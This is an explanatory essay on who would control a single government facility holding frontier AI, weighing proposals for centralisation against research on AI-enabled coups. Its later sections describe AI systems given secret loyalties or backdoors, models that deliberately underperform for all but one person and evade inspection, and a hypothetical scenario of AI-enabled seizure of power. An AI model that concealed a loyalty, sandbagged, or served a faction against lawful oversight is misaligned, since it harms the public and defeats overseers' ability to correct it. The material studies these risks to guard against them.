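# Control of advanced AI in a single military or government facility, and how internal power struggles can shift it

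## What it means to control an AI facility

A central facility is a single site, run by a military or government, that holds the most capable AI models and the computers to train and run them. As of December 2026, no single facility holds the world's frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time). Private companies in the United States and China hold them in many data centers.

State ownership has nonetheless entered political debate. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a draft bill by the US senator Marsha Blackburn mentions possible nationalisation in connection with artificial superintelligence. Ackerman (2026) demanded nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Some advisers have proposed going further and gathering the models at one guarded site.

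Control of such a facility would matter far beyond it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the political shocks that very fast AI progress could bring, lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a danger alongside takeover by AI. Officials, military officers and security services within the state would have reason to compete for control of the facility.

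### Weights, compute and access rights

A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using huge amounts of data, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. If a thief copies the weights, the owner may not notice, because the originals are still in place.

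Compute means the chips, power and data centers needed to train and run a model. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measures it in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common AI processor) that would supply the same computing power. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. That year OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve its users. Every developer has to divide its compute between these uses, because chips that are busy answering users' questions are not available to train the next model.

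Access rights determine what each person is allowed to do with a model. Some people can only ask it questions, while others can switch off its safeguards, retrain it, copy its weights or read logs of other people's questions. Very few can grant these rights to others. Two customers of the same company can also have very different access. Anthropic, another American developer, gave its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and to organisations responsible for critical software, and offered the public a version named Fable 5.

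### Who holds frontier AI in late 2026

Epoch AI's estimates of computing power at the end of 2025 cover five of the top developers. OpenAI ranks first, followed by Google DeepMind with about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic with 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory with 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI with 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

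Not all of these developers own their machines. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. So two of the leading companies control their models' weights but own little of the compute they use. Ownership of the chips is concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google, the largest owner, had around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022 (Epoch AI, *Who owns the world's compute?*). Much of this hardware is probably used for work other than frontier AI (Epoch AI, *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI*).

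Governments have some influence over this system without owning it. The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation. It also cited reports that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An executive order that June created a voluntary channel for companies to show the government new models before release. In September executives of six companies signed a White House pledge on outside reviews and risk assessments, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that the pledge seems to have no legal force. China's government steers its developers through licensing, procurement and party channels, but mostly leaves them under private or semi-private ownership.

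### The layers of control

Military writers usually treat control as a commander's authority over the activities of subordinate organisations. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An officer at an AI facility could easily have the first kind of control without the second, with every right to give orders but no means of getting a model to carry them out.

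Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, because an organisation contains smaller groups with their own goals. Such a group becomes a faction when its members act together to take control from others in the organisation.

A controller needs seven things to achieve its goals through a central facility, and can lose any one of them without losing the others.

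| Layer | What it consists of | How a controller can lose it and keep the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Buildings, gates, guards | The guards bar the controller at the gate, while loyal staff go on running the models over a remote link. |
| Compute | Chips, power, cooling | The electricity supplier cuts the power, and intact weights sit on idle machines. |
| Weights | The model files | Someone copies the files elsewhere, and the controller still has a full set but is no longer the only holder. |
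| Access rights | Accounts, keys, permissions | An administrator cancels the controller's credentials, which leaves a guard force, for example, holding a building full of machines it cannot log in to. |
| Staff | Engineers and operators | The engineers resign or refuse to work, and the machines run only until the first serious fault. |
| The model's obedience | Whose instructions the model follows | Bad training or tampering leaves the model serving someone else, though every password still works. |
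| Legal authority | The lawful right to give orders | A court or legislature withdraws the mandate, and each further order is unlawful even if the machines carry it out. |

These losses take effect at different speeds. A power cut stops work at once, whereas the loss of the engineers may take weeks to show. A court ruling does not affect the machines until someone who controls another layer decides to comply with it.

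### An imagined facility

Suppose that a country has gathered its frontier models in one guarded compound under its defence ministry. Six parties share control of it.

- The site commander, an army officer, holds the site, including the guard force and the electrical substation. Since the commander can cut the power, the commander also has a veto over compute, but has no account on the system.
- The project director, a civilian scientist, runs the compute from day to day and decides which teams and ministries get machine time. The director also sets the aims of training, and so has the formal say over the model's obedience.
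- The security chief, on loan from the intelligence service, issues access rights and has custody of the weights. By withdrawing a clearance the chief can also remove anyone from the staff.
- The technical staff, a few hundred engineers, hold the staff layer simply by being the people who know how the systems work. They alone can check or alter what the model does, which puts its obedience in their hands in practice.
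- The minister of defence holds legal authority over the project by delegation. The minister also appoints the director and sets the budget, and so determines how much compute there is to run.
- The head of government holds final legal authority, within limits that the legislature and the courts set, and can dismiss the minister. Every other layer reaches the head of government only through someone else.

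No one here controls all seven layers, and several layers have more than one holder. For example, three people have some control over compute: the commander through the substation, the director through the work schedule, and the minister through the budget.

### Four ways control can shift

Most changes of control over a government body are lawful, and many are routine. In a lawful reorganisation, someone with the legal power to do so moves the facility to another ministry or puts a new official in charge of it, and the courts can review the decision. In October 2026, for example, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new federal task force on AI, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The Super Intelligence Force, as Trump named it, includes senior officials from the defence department and the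 Federal Trade Commission, and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. It coordinates policy and is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so creating it moved no weights or chips, but it gave an intelligence chief the lead on AI across the federal government. At the imagined facility, the head of government might go further and lawfully transfer the whole compound from the defence ministry to the intelligence service, and the commander would then lose control of the gate.

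Bureaucratic capture is slower. A faction gains layers of control through decisions that each look like routine administration, such as an appointment or a line in a budget. If the security chief kept refusing clearances to the director's recruits, most of the engineers would in time owe their posts to the security office. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes a similar pattern in national governments, called executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one through legal channels. In Turkey, one of Bermeo's cases, a law let the national intelligence agency collect data from any entity in the country without a judge's permission. The *Incumbent takeovers* dataset lists 495 events in which sitting leaders expanded their own power, across 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. Bermeo's leaders had won elections and put their changes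 to a vote or decreed them openly, whereas the security chief of a secret facility answers to no voters and works where few outsiders can look.

In an executive coup, also called a self-coup or autogolpe, a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful power. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 of them between 1950 and 2022. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and used troops to try to shut the National Assembly. All 190 members present voted to end martial law, and it was over within hours. Such failures are unusual. Political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright wrote in Asia Times that more than four in five self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders succeed, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts.

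Whether executive coups are becoming more common depends partly on the definition. Bermeo found only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Chin and Wright found that a third of all attempts by elected leaders since 1946 came in the decade before they wrote. The two counts cover different periods and also use different definitions. Bermeo counted leaders who suspended the constitution outright, but only about one in five self-coup leaders in Chin and Wright's data did that. The rest attacked a court, a legislature or an election without suspending the constitution. At the imagined facility, an executive coup might begin with the head of government ordering staff to keep using the models after a court had forbidden it. The order would come down the normal chain of command and could look like any other order to the commander and the engineers.

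A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state or its armed forces, using force or the threat of it. In a coup from below, those people are subordinates. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, whose dataset many later studies use, require that the attempt be illegal and overt, come from the military or other elites within the state, and aim to unseat the sitting chief executive. No deaths are required, and most attempts are bloodless. An attempt succeeds if its leaders seize power and hold it for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary.

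Seizing an AI site is a coup only if the aim is to remove the chief executive. Powell and Thyne leave out the South Vietnamese officers who dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders in December 1964, because the officers did not try to remove the president. By the same rule, a site commander who locks the compound and demands a bigger budget has committed a mutiny rather than a coup. A coup from below occurs when the commander, the security chief or the minister uses the facility, or threatens to withhold it, to drive out the head of government. Either a head of government or a subordinate could attempt an AI-enabled coup, in which AI systems would do work that would otherwise need many willing people.

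### Struggles without force

A dispute over machine time can change who rules if the state has come to depend on the facility for work such as analysing intelligence or planning military operations, even though such a dispute fits none of the standard definitions of a coup. Chin and colleagues describe any working system of control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The minister in the imagined country is part of such a loop, receiving the models' findings, making decisions and issuing orders. If the security chief limits the minister to a daily summary written by the security office, the minister still signs the orders but bases decisions on what the chief chooses to pass on.

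Budget decisions shift control more slowly, but may shift it more deeply. Suppose the project director loses an argument over money, and half the machines go to a team that answers to the intelligence service. That team then trains the next model and chooses what it will refuse and whose instructions it will put first. When the new model replaces the old one across the government, the director still has a title, an office and most of the original staff, but the intelligence service controls the model that ministries use.

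In a milder case in June 2026, the US government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, saying it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon, which provides cloud services to AI developers, had reportedly warned officials, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Anthropic still owned the model, but for a time it could not decide alone who could use it. The Cairo Review described the decision as improvised among cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House, and said it was still unclear who has the authority to release or restrict a frontier model.

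Shifts of this kind are hard to resist because there is no obvious moment to do so. Everyone can see that something is wrong when troops stand outside a parliament, but not when an access list is revised, and the people hurt by the revision may be unable to discuss it outside a classified room. Bermeo similarly observes that democracies are particularly hard to defend when the situation is fluid and ill-defined.

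Losing a budget fight does not usually mean losing power permanently, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, cautions that concentrated access to AI does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. The effects depend on accountability, on whether people can contest decisions, and on how authority is distributed in practice. They also depend on what alternatives exist. An American agency that lost access to one company's model in late 2026 could turn to another company, but a ministry in the imagined country could not, because all of the country's frontier models are in the same compound.

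## The case for one secure government facility

No country has built a compound like the imagined one, but since 2024 several American writers and advisory bodies have argued for something close to it. The idea reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* online. In its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at every kind of mental work.

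The argument, which later advocates mostly share, has four steps:

1. Frontier AI will decide which countries are powerful.
2. Private companies cannot keep it from foreign states.
3. Only a state can guard it.
4. Elected leaders have a better claim to command it than company executives do.

If all four hold, a government should control frontier AI. The reasons for putting it at a single site are separate and more practical, and concern the speed of construction and the security of cables.

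### Frontier AI as national power

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce new weapons, much better hacking and very fast economic growth. A lead of a few months could decide a war, and the entire American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He therefore groups AI with nuclear weapons rather than with the internet. He expects civilian uses to follow after the dangerous period, much as Boeing built bombers with the military before using the technology in the 707 airliner.

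In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The recommendation was the first of 32 in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted to approve. Commissioner Jacob Helberg argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

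Two months later the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, sent its own proposal, the *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. The group judged that the United States still had the better models, and that its private AI investment in 2023 was almost nine times China's. But it thought China was better organised to compete. China had two state-backed institutes openly pursuing AGI, while the United States had no national AGI programme. China also generated about twice as much electricity.

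### Why companies might fail to protect their models

Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He says AI companies are still start-ups, and competition rewards them for speed. If they carry on as they are, he argues, China can steal their methods and model weights, and any American lead will disappear.

The most detailed evidence comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that works on AI and national security. It draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, data center builders, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at the leading AI companies. Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI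 company in the United States.

Much of what Harris and Harris heard concerned insiders. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws. One could give access to the company's most valuable model weights, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. The researcher said managers and security staff knew of the flaws and left them open for months. Insiders can also leak ideas, which locked servers do not protect. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea about training can make the process ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain such an idea to another in ten minutes.

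Recruitment is another difficulty. According to a senior researcher at one company, well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad, and many are Chinese nationals. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that the Chinese state puts pressure on people through their relatives and property in China. Harris and Harris stress that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American AI, and they want faster vetting so that a national project could keep hiring foreign talent. But they accept that the project would lose some of its best people if vetting were strict.

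Readers cannot check much of this, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and the published text has many redactions. The public record contains narrower cases, in which a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms and a Chinese hacking group targeted OpenAI employees with deceptive emails. They show that China tries to penetrate AI companies and sometimes succeeds, but the claim that it has penetrated every company is the judgement of a former defence official with counterintelligence experience, which Harris and Harris share. They also acknowledge that most of the companies had improved their security somewhat since Gladstone's previous report in 2024.

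Harris and Harris's best-known figure concerns sabotage rather than theft. In November 2024 they toured a working data center, worth about $2 billion, with former special forces and intelligence personnel. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months, perhaps a year. These are two people's estimates for one site, and nobody tested them. Harris and Harris also say the weakness could be fixed fairly cheaply, for a few hundred thousand dollars. The example is good evidence that the owners had overlooked a serious risk, but weaker evidence that a private owner could not deal with it.

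Rivals can also catch up without theft. Harris and Harris describe Chinese developers as genuine contenders even without espionage, and point out that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's best public model on many tests. Perfect security would slow such a rival only to the extent that the rival depends on stolen work.

### What a state can do that a company cannot

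Governments can impose conditions on staff that few private employers would attempt. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms built for classified material, and less freedom to leave. The state would eventually have to defend the data centers against physical attack.

The government also has classified knowledge of foreign intelligence services' most advanced techniques, so Harris and Harris argue that only American intelligence agencies can work out what a building or a chip must withstand. One former military security specialist told them that no AI chip could be considered safe from a foreign state unless the National Security Agency or the CIA had helped design it. Other interviewees insisted that walls and guards would never be enough. They wanted a counterintelligence team to seek out hostile services and act against them, which a company has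 no authority to do.

The proposed standard for the facility is Security Level 5, the top of a scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. A system at this level should resist the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It would need an isolated network, regular inspection of every device, and components from trusted suppliers, though many parts in today's data centers come from China. A former Israeli intelligence operative told Harris and Harris that even people who have read the RAND report underestimate how hard this would be. Another specialist thought that Level 4, the next level down, would take 18 months to two years and a massive investment.

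These are strong reasons for the state to help guard frontier AI, but weaker reasons for it to take command, because a government can supply vetting, intelligence and armed guards to a company it does not own. Defence contractors already work this way, and Aschenbrenner cites the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin as a possible model. The case for government command depends more on who has the right to give orders.

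### Elected leaders or company executives

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon, and that democracies have long agreed to put weapons under elected governments. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. If companies build superintelligence alone, he warns, a chief executive might be able to overthrow the US government, and would not need the staff's help because AI would by then have replaced most of them. He therefore presents government control as a cautious alternative to the radical proposal of private control.

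The argument relies on the record of old institutions. Aschenbrenner observes that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wished, but that laws, courts and habits, including generals' readiness to refuse illegal orders, restrain them. Nobody tries to check that power by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. AI companies' special governance arrangements, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested". This seems to refer to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

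Some people inside the industry agree. During Jeremie Harris's visit to one AI company, a researcher took him aside and asked him to recommend that the government nationalise frontier research, according to Harris and Harris. Altman said in early 2026 that it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", as quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

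When Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the Manhattan-style programme, about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he replied that most people would rather the US government had the capability than China's. He may well be right, but his argument only compares the two states and doesn't address who within the US government should be in charge.

The argument that relies on elected leaders also doesn't apply to a country that does not elect them. Harris and Harris expect that a superintelligence under the Chinese Communist Party would in practice belong to Xi Jinping alone. Other senior officials who saw their own positions at risk might fight for power and perhaps attempt a coup. Harris and Harris think an American project would be safer because it could have checks and public oversight, but they say it would have to build these in from the start. They look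 to the nuclear chain of command as a model.

Aschenbrenner concedes that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks would be. Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner advises against repeating that secrecy and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. This part of the case still assumes that institutions that have restrained generals would also restrain whoever runs an AI project.

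### Why one remote site

The Special Competitive Studies Project comes closest to describing a central facility. It recommends a "Washington D.C. AGI System", a very large group of AI computers on a regional military base. A general would lead the project, and the president's AI czar would oversee it. The project is modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production in 2020. The general would nearly combine the jobs of site commander and project director in the imagined facility.

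In a memo, the Special Competitive Studies Project gives two reasons for choosing a military base. Government users would have ready access to the AI, and construction would go faster because military sites can get permits quickly and have their own engineers. Neither reason requires all the work to be at one base, and the group also asks for several AGI projects to run in parallel, since more than one is affordable and variety improves the odds of success.

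Security is a stronger argument for building from scratch. The computers in an ordinary data center give off faint signals that a skilled spy can read. Protection against this depends on the building's layout, including the distance between the servers and the outer walls, so it is very hard to add later. Harris and Harris knew of several teams studying whether an existing data center could meet the required standard, and the teams' preliminary answer was no.

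They want the new buildings to be far from cities, preferably in the middle of the country, for several reasons:

- Foreign agents find it easier to hide surveillance among the noise and business of a city.
- An attack on a remote site would harm fewer bystanders.
- Local planning records and freedom of information requests could reveal sensitive details about a site under ordinary municipal administration.

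Researchers used to San Francisco might not want to move to a secure government facility and live under surveillance. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would go anyway, because they see the work as a calling.

The argument for one location rather than several depends on how vulnerable the cables between sites would be. If the project spread its computers over campuses in different states, they would have to exchange data constantly. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that these links would be too vulnerable to foreign governments, even on dedicated fibre lines. The details are secret, which makes the claim hard to assess. Harris and Harris also leave some room for several locations, since they write of "sites" in the plural and say that if the project does have to spread out, it should monitor the cables continuously.

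Electricity limits how much compute one site can hold. Harris and Harris believe that, with large gas turbines and exemptions from environmental rules, a single location could have 3 to 5 gigawatts within a few years, enough for about 2 million H100 chips. The Energy Department told them in December 2024 that more than 1 gigawatt in one place was impossible within the next couple of years, but they guess that the officials were considering only low-carbon power. Newer chips do more work per watt. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, 5 gigawatts would support about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Five of the top developers had around 6 million between them at the end of 2025, so a facility of this size could hold more compute than any one of them had then, but not as much as all five combined.

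Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that foreign governments would notice the project because it would use so much energy. Harris and Harris expect that China would respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American site, which would affect whether the facility made the United States safer overall.

### Who would own it and who would run it

The four proposals agree on the goal of American leadership, but differ over how much the government should take into its own hands.

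| Proposal | Location | Leadership | Role of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | A secure location for the core researchers | The national security state, perhaps through a joint venture | AI developers merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | None specified | Left to the executive branch | They do the work under multiyear contracts |
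| Special Competitive Studies Project | A regional military base, alongside parallel projects | A general, under the president's AI czar | Left for the government to clarify |
| Harris and Harris | New remote sites, preferably close together | The Energy Department, in a supervisory role | They build and run the AI in partnership with the government |

The Commission's recommendation is much milder than the phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests. It recommended contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and asked the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves orders to the front of the queue at American suppliers. Kuiken told Axios that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had also worked through contracts with industry. Under such a plan, companies could keep the site, the model weights and the staff, and the government would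 influence them mainly through funding and priority access to supplies.

Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should own the project. They conclude that if one department is to oversee it, that will probably have to be the Department of Energy. The department has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure, security and the control of nuclear materials, and it can sustain bigger projects than DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. However, it has limited experience with the kind of supercomputer that trains modern AI.

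Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed, including some within government, doubted that the government could run the project well from day to day. Frontier AI changes too fast for government departments, which find it hard to make the quick decisions about people and money that it requires. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while private companies did most of the technical work.

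Aschenbrenner has similar doubts. He recalls that in the early days of American atomic research, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive only $6,000. Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the bomb by at least a year. Aschenbrenner is also not confident that a government AI project would handle the safety problems competently, but he supports one because the alternative looks worse to him.

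The government would also struggle to pay for everything. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, which Harris and Harris compare to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. They propose that private investors keep funding the AI itself in return for a share of the profits, while the government pays for security, control and oversight.

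This would leave the government with less control than "ownership" implies. If company engineers train and run the models, the companies still control the staff and probably many of the access rights. If the government hires those engineers to gain more control, it takes on the daily management that the specialists thought it would do badly.

### The advocates since 2024

Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion, and does not appear to have publicly revised his argument for a government project. Fortune (2025) found that critics considered his ideas well packaged rather than new, while investors credited him with unusual foresight. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's forecasts in May 2026 and found most of its political programme unfulfilled. The leading companies had not merged and Congress had not approved trillions of dollars in spending. Dubach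 called this verdict provisional, and Aschenbrenner's window for the project to start runs to 2028.

Dubach also describes the essay as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation of an industry in American history, and finds this hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's professed faith in the private sector. The description goes too far, because Aschenbrenner wrote that the project need not involve literal nationalisation and presented his main claim as a prediction about what governments will do. But in the same chapter he called the project the only sane option, so he was also recommending it.

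In February 2025, Kuiken and the vice-chair, Randall Schriver, were still promoting the Commission's idea, and Kuiken wanted to start before intelligence agencies had proof that China was ahead, Axios reported. Altman was sympathetic to the idea of a government project, but a year later he told his audience that it did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory", according to Futurism.

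## The case that one facility invites a seizure of power

Opponents of the central project that Aschenbrenner favors share his fear that a company's chief executive could use AI to overthrow the state. But they argue that a general, a project director or a president could use the same AI to do the same, and that fewer people could resist if there were only one project.

The fullest version of this argument is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research centre in Oxford. It starts by noting that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, whereas sufficiently advanced AI could do their jobs without refusing. The report names three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

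### How the three risk factors arise

Singular loyalty is an AI system's open obedience to one person or small group over the law and institutions. It can develop without any plot. In one of Forethought's examples, engineers at an AI project ask for ethical limits on the system that will replace senior staff. Managers reply that limits would harm productivity, and the finished system will do anything that isn't illegal. In another, a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which they should obey when the two conflict.

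Forethought expects many people to insist that government AI follow the law. But correct behaviour is hard to specify because leaders have legitimate authority. For example, it is unclear what a military AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when two authorities disagree about what is legal.

An AI system with a secret loyalty is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone it should. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI project is the most likely person to create such a system, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try. In April 2025, building one would have been very difficult. Researchers had trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was crude and easy to find, and the work would have needed many skilled people who might have noticed its purpose.

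Automated research would remove many of those witnesses and let one generation of AI systems pass the loyalty on to the next. A defence ministry could then inspect a new weapon thoroughly and find nothing, because the tampering happened much earlier, inside the laboratory. Forethought worries that inspectors will have weaker AI than the project they inspect, or will not see enough of the model and its training data. It does not assume that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one.

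Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities. This can happen when the number of frontier projects falls, whether because costs rise, the leader uses AI to speed up its own research, or a government merges rival projects. Access can also narrow within each project. Managers restrict dangerous capabilities for good security reasons, but a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand an exemption. Researchers replaced by AI no longer need access. Outsiders may not know how far ahead the project is, because in April 2025 no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

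Each factor can produce the others:

- A director whose AI staff obey openly can order them to build a secret loyalty into the next model.
- A head of state with exclusive access can get better advice than any opponent on how to win the political fight over whom military AI obeys.
- A secretly loyal model can do its best work for one person and underperform for everyone else, which gives that person exclusive access even if many people have accounts.

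Singular loyalty and exclusive access are not equally dangerous on their own, however. In AXRP's *46 – Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson said that a head of state might need only singular loyalty to seize power, because a leader has little need for brilliant strategy if all the military robots obey them. He was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough. Its most obvious use would be to get loyal systems into the government and the army.

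Davidson also pointed out that an AI company has exclusive access to its own models by default, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in their development to get it. A central facility would be such an intervention. The head of government can already argue openly for loyal military systems, and the facility would add exclusive access, the one advantage that a company starts with.

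### Why one project would be worse than several

Forethought considers the risk serious even with several equally capable companies, but significantly higher with one.

One reason is that nobody outside a single project could check its models, because the project would know far more than anyone else about how to create and detect secret loyalties. It could inspect itself, but the AI systems it used to do so might share the loyalty they were meant to detect. If several projects had similar capabilities, a government could use one project's models to monitor another's. The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead the single project is. Inspectors with slightly older models and full access to the training records might still detect many secret loyalties, and a government that insisted on both from the start would be in a better position than the one Forethought describes.

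A single project would also have less reason to share its capabilities, because it could withhold its best model without losing customers to a competitor. Evidence from 2026 only partly supports this, since Anthropic kept Mythos from the public despite having strong competitors. But other developers were working towards similar models, so Anthropic's exclusive position was likely to be short.

Finally, every institution would depend on one supplier of AI. If the project's systems had a secret loyalty or a security flaw, so would the systems used by the army, the ministries and the bodies meant to oversee them. Buying weapons from several manufacturers would not solve this if they all used the project's AI to design their products. The risk remains even if everyone at the facility is honest, because an outsider who found one flaw could exploit it in all of these institutions.

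However, Forethought accepts that a single project could reduce other dangers. It might end a reckless race between companies, spend more on safety and protect the weights better from foreign spies. Forethought therefore advises governments to centralise only if they must to reduce other risks, and to build in safeguards against a coup if they do.

### Project Prometheus

Forethought uses an invented American case to show how the factors combine. Its main character, Dr Nathan Reeves, has a post like that of the project director in the imagined facility, but far fewer people around him. The case has no site commander or security chief.

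| What happens | Layer that changes hands | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| In 2030 the US government puts frontier AI development and compute under one authority, Project Prometheus, and gives Reeves very broad powers to lead it. | Compute and, in effect, weights move to the project. Reeves receives legal authority by delegation. | The president, Congress and the courts, by narrowing his powers or withholding money |
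| The project builds an AI system that can improve itself. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. | Staff, and the model's open obedience | The researchers, by objecting or going to Congress before they leave; the officials who can dismiss Reeves |
| Reeves starts to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. He consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use. | Access rights | Any official able to demand the same access or to read the records of his conversations |
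| The adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to Reeves, and he orders his AI workforce to do it. | The model's obedience, now in secret and for every later model | Almost nobody inside, unless the AI systems refuse; outside inspectors with full training records |
| The new systems pass rigorous security tests, because no outside organisation has AI good enough to find the loyalty. | None, but an important check fails | A second developer with comparable models; the defence department, by refusing to deploy what it cannot verify |
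| The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly obey Reeves. | Control of armed force, beyond the facility's own layers | Commanders who keep human crews or equipment from an independent supplier |
| The president tries to escalate a conflict abroad. Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. | Legal authority, which Reeves claims without lawfully holding it | Human forces strong enough to oppose the robots, if any remain |

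In Forethought's scenario, nobody tries to stop Reeves until the robots are in position. Many people could have stopped him during the first two steps, but he was appointing, dismissing and automating within his powers, so those steps look like bureaucratic capture. Only the last step, an open move against the president, fits Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt. By then the people with legal authority over Reeves have no force that will obey them.

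Control of the site never changes hands. An officer who controls the substation could halt the project at any time before the weapons are deployed, but would have no obvious reason to, because guarding the site would not reveal a secret loyalty. After deployment, cutting the power would stop the training of new models but might not stop robots that carry their own software.

Several steps in this scenario are weak, and Davidson has pointed out some of them himself. He said on the AXRP podcast that a real automated military would probably consist of hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment. A plotter's hidden control would have to go undetected through the whole design process, while contractors reviewed the plans and the armed forces searched for Chinese tampering. He thought this might prove impossible. Someone might also expose the plot years later by testing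 a stored copy of an old model, and the plotter could not know in advance which tests people would invent.

These difficulties apply to a project director like Reeves, who depends on secret loyalty. They matter much less to a head of government, who can demand obedience in public and call it the normal chain of command. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state moves all frontier AI into a new agency, citing national security, gains sole use of its best systems, and over several elections becomes strong enough to dissolve the legislature. This scenario requires no secret loyalty, and it is the more worrying of the two for a central facility because the facility lawfully answers to the person who seizes power.

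### Snap coups

Reeves's seizure of power takes years, but Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility of a much faster one in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They examine the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will gain overwhelming power over all others. They cite Aschenbrenner, among others, for this view. They observe that a state could win such a race and then fail to hold together, especially if it is a democracy, because whoever controls the AI could override any political or military authority. They call this a "snap coup".

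In their example, an engineer or an outside hacker could also take over the system by adding a backdoor, a hidden means of control. Neither would need Reeves's rank, mandate or years of appointments.

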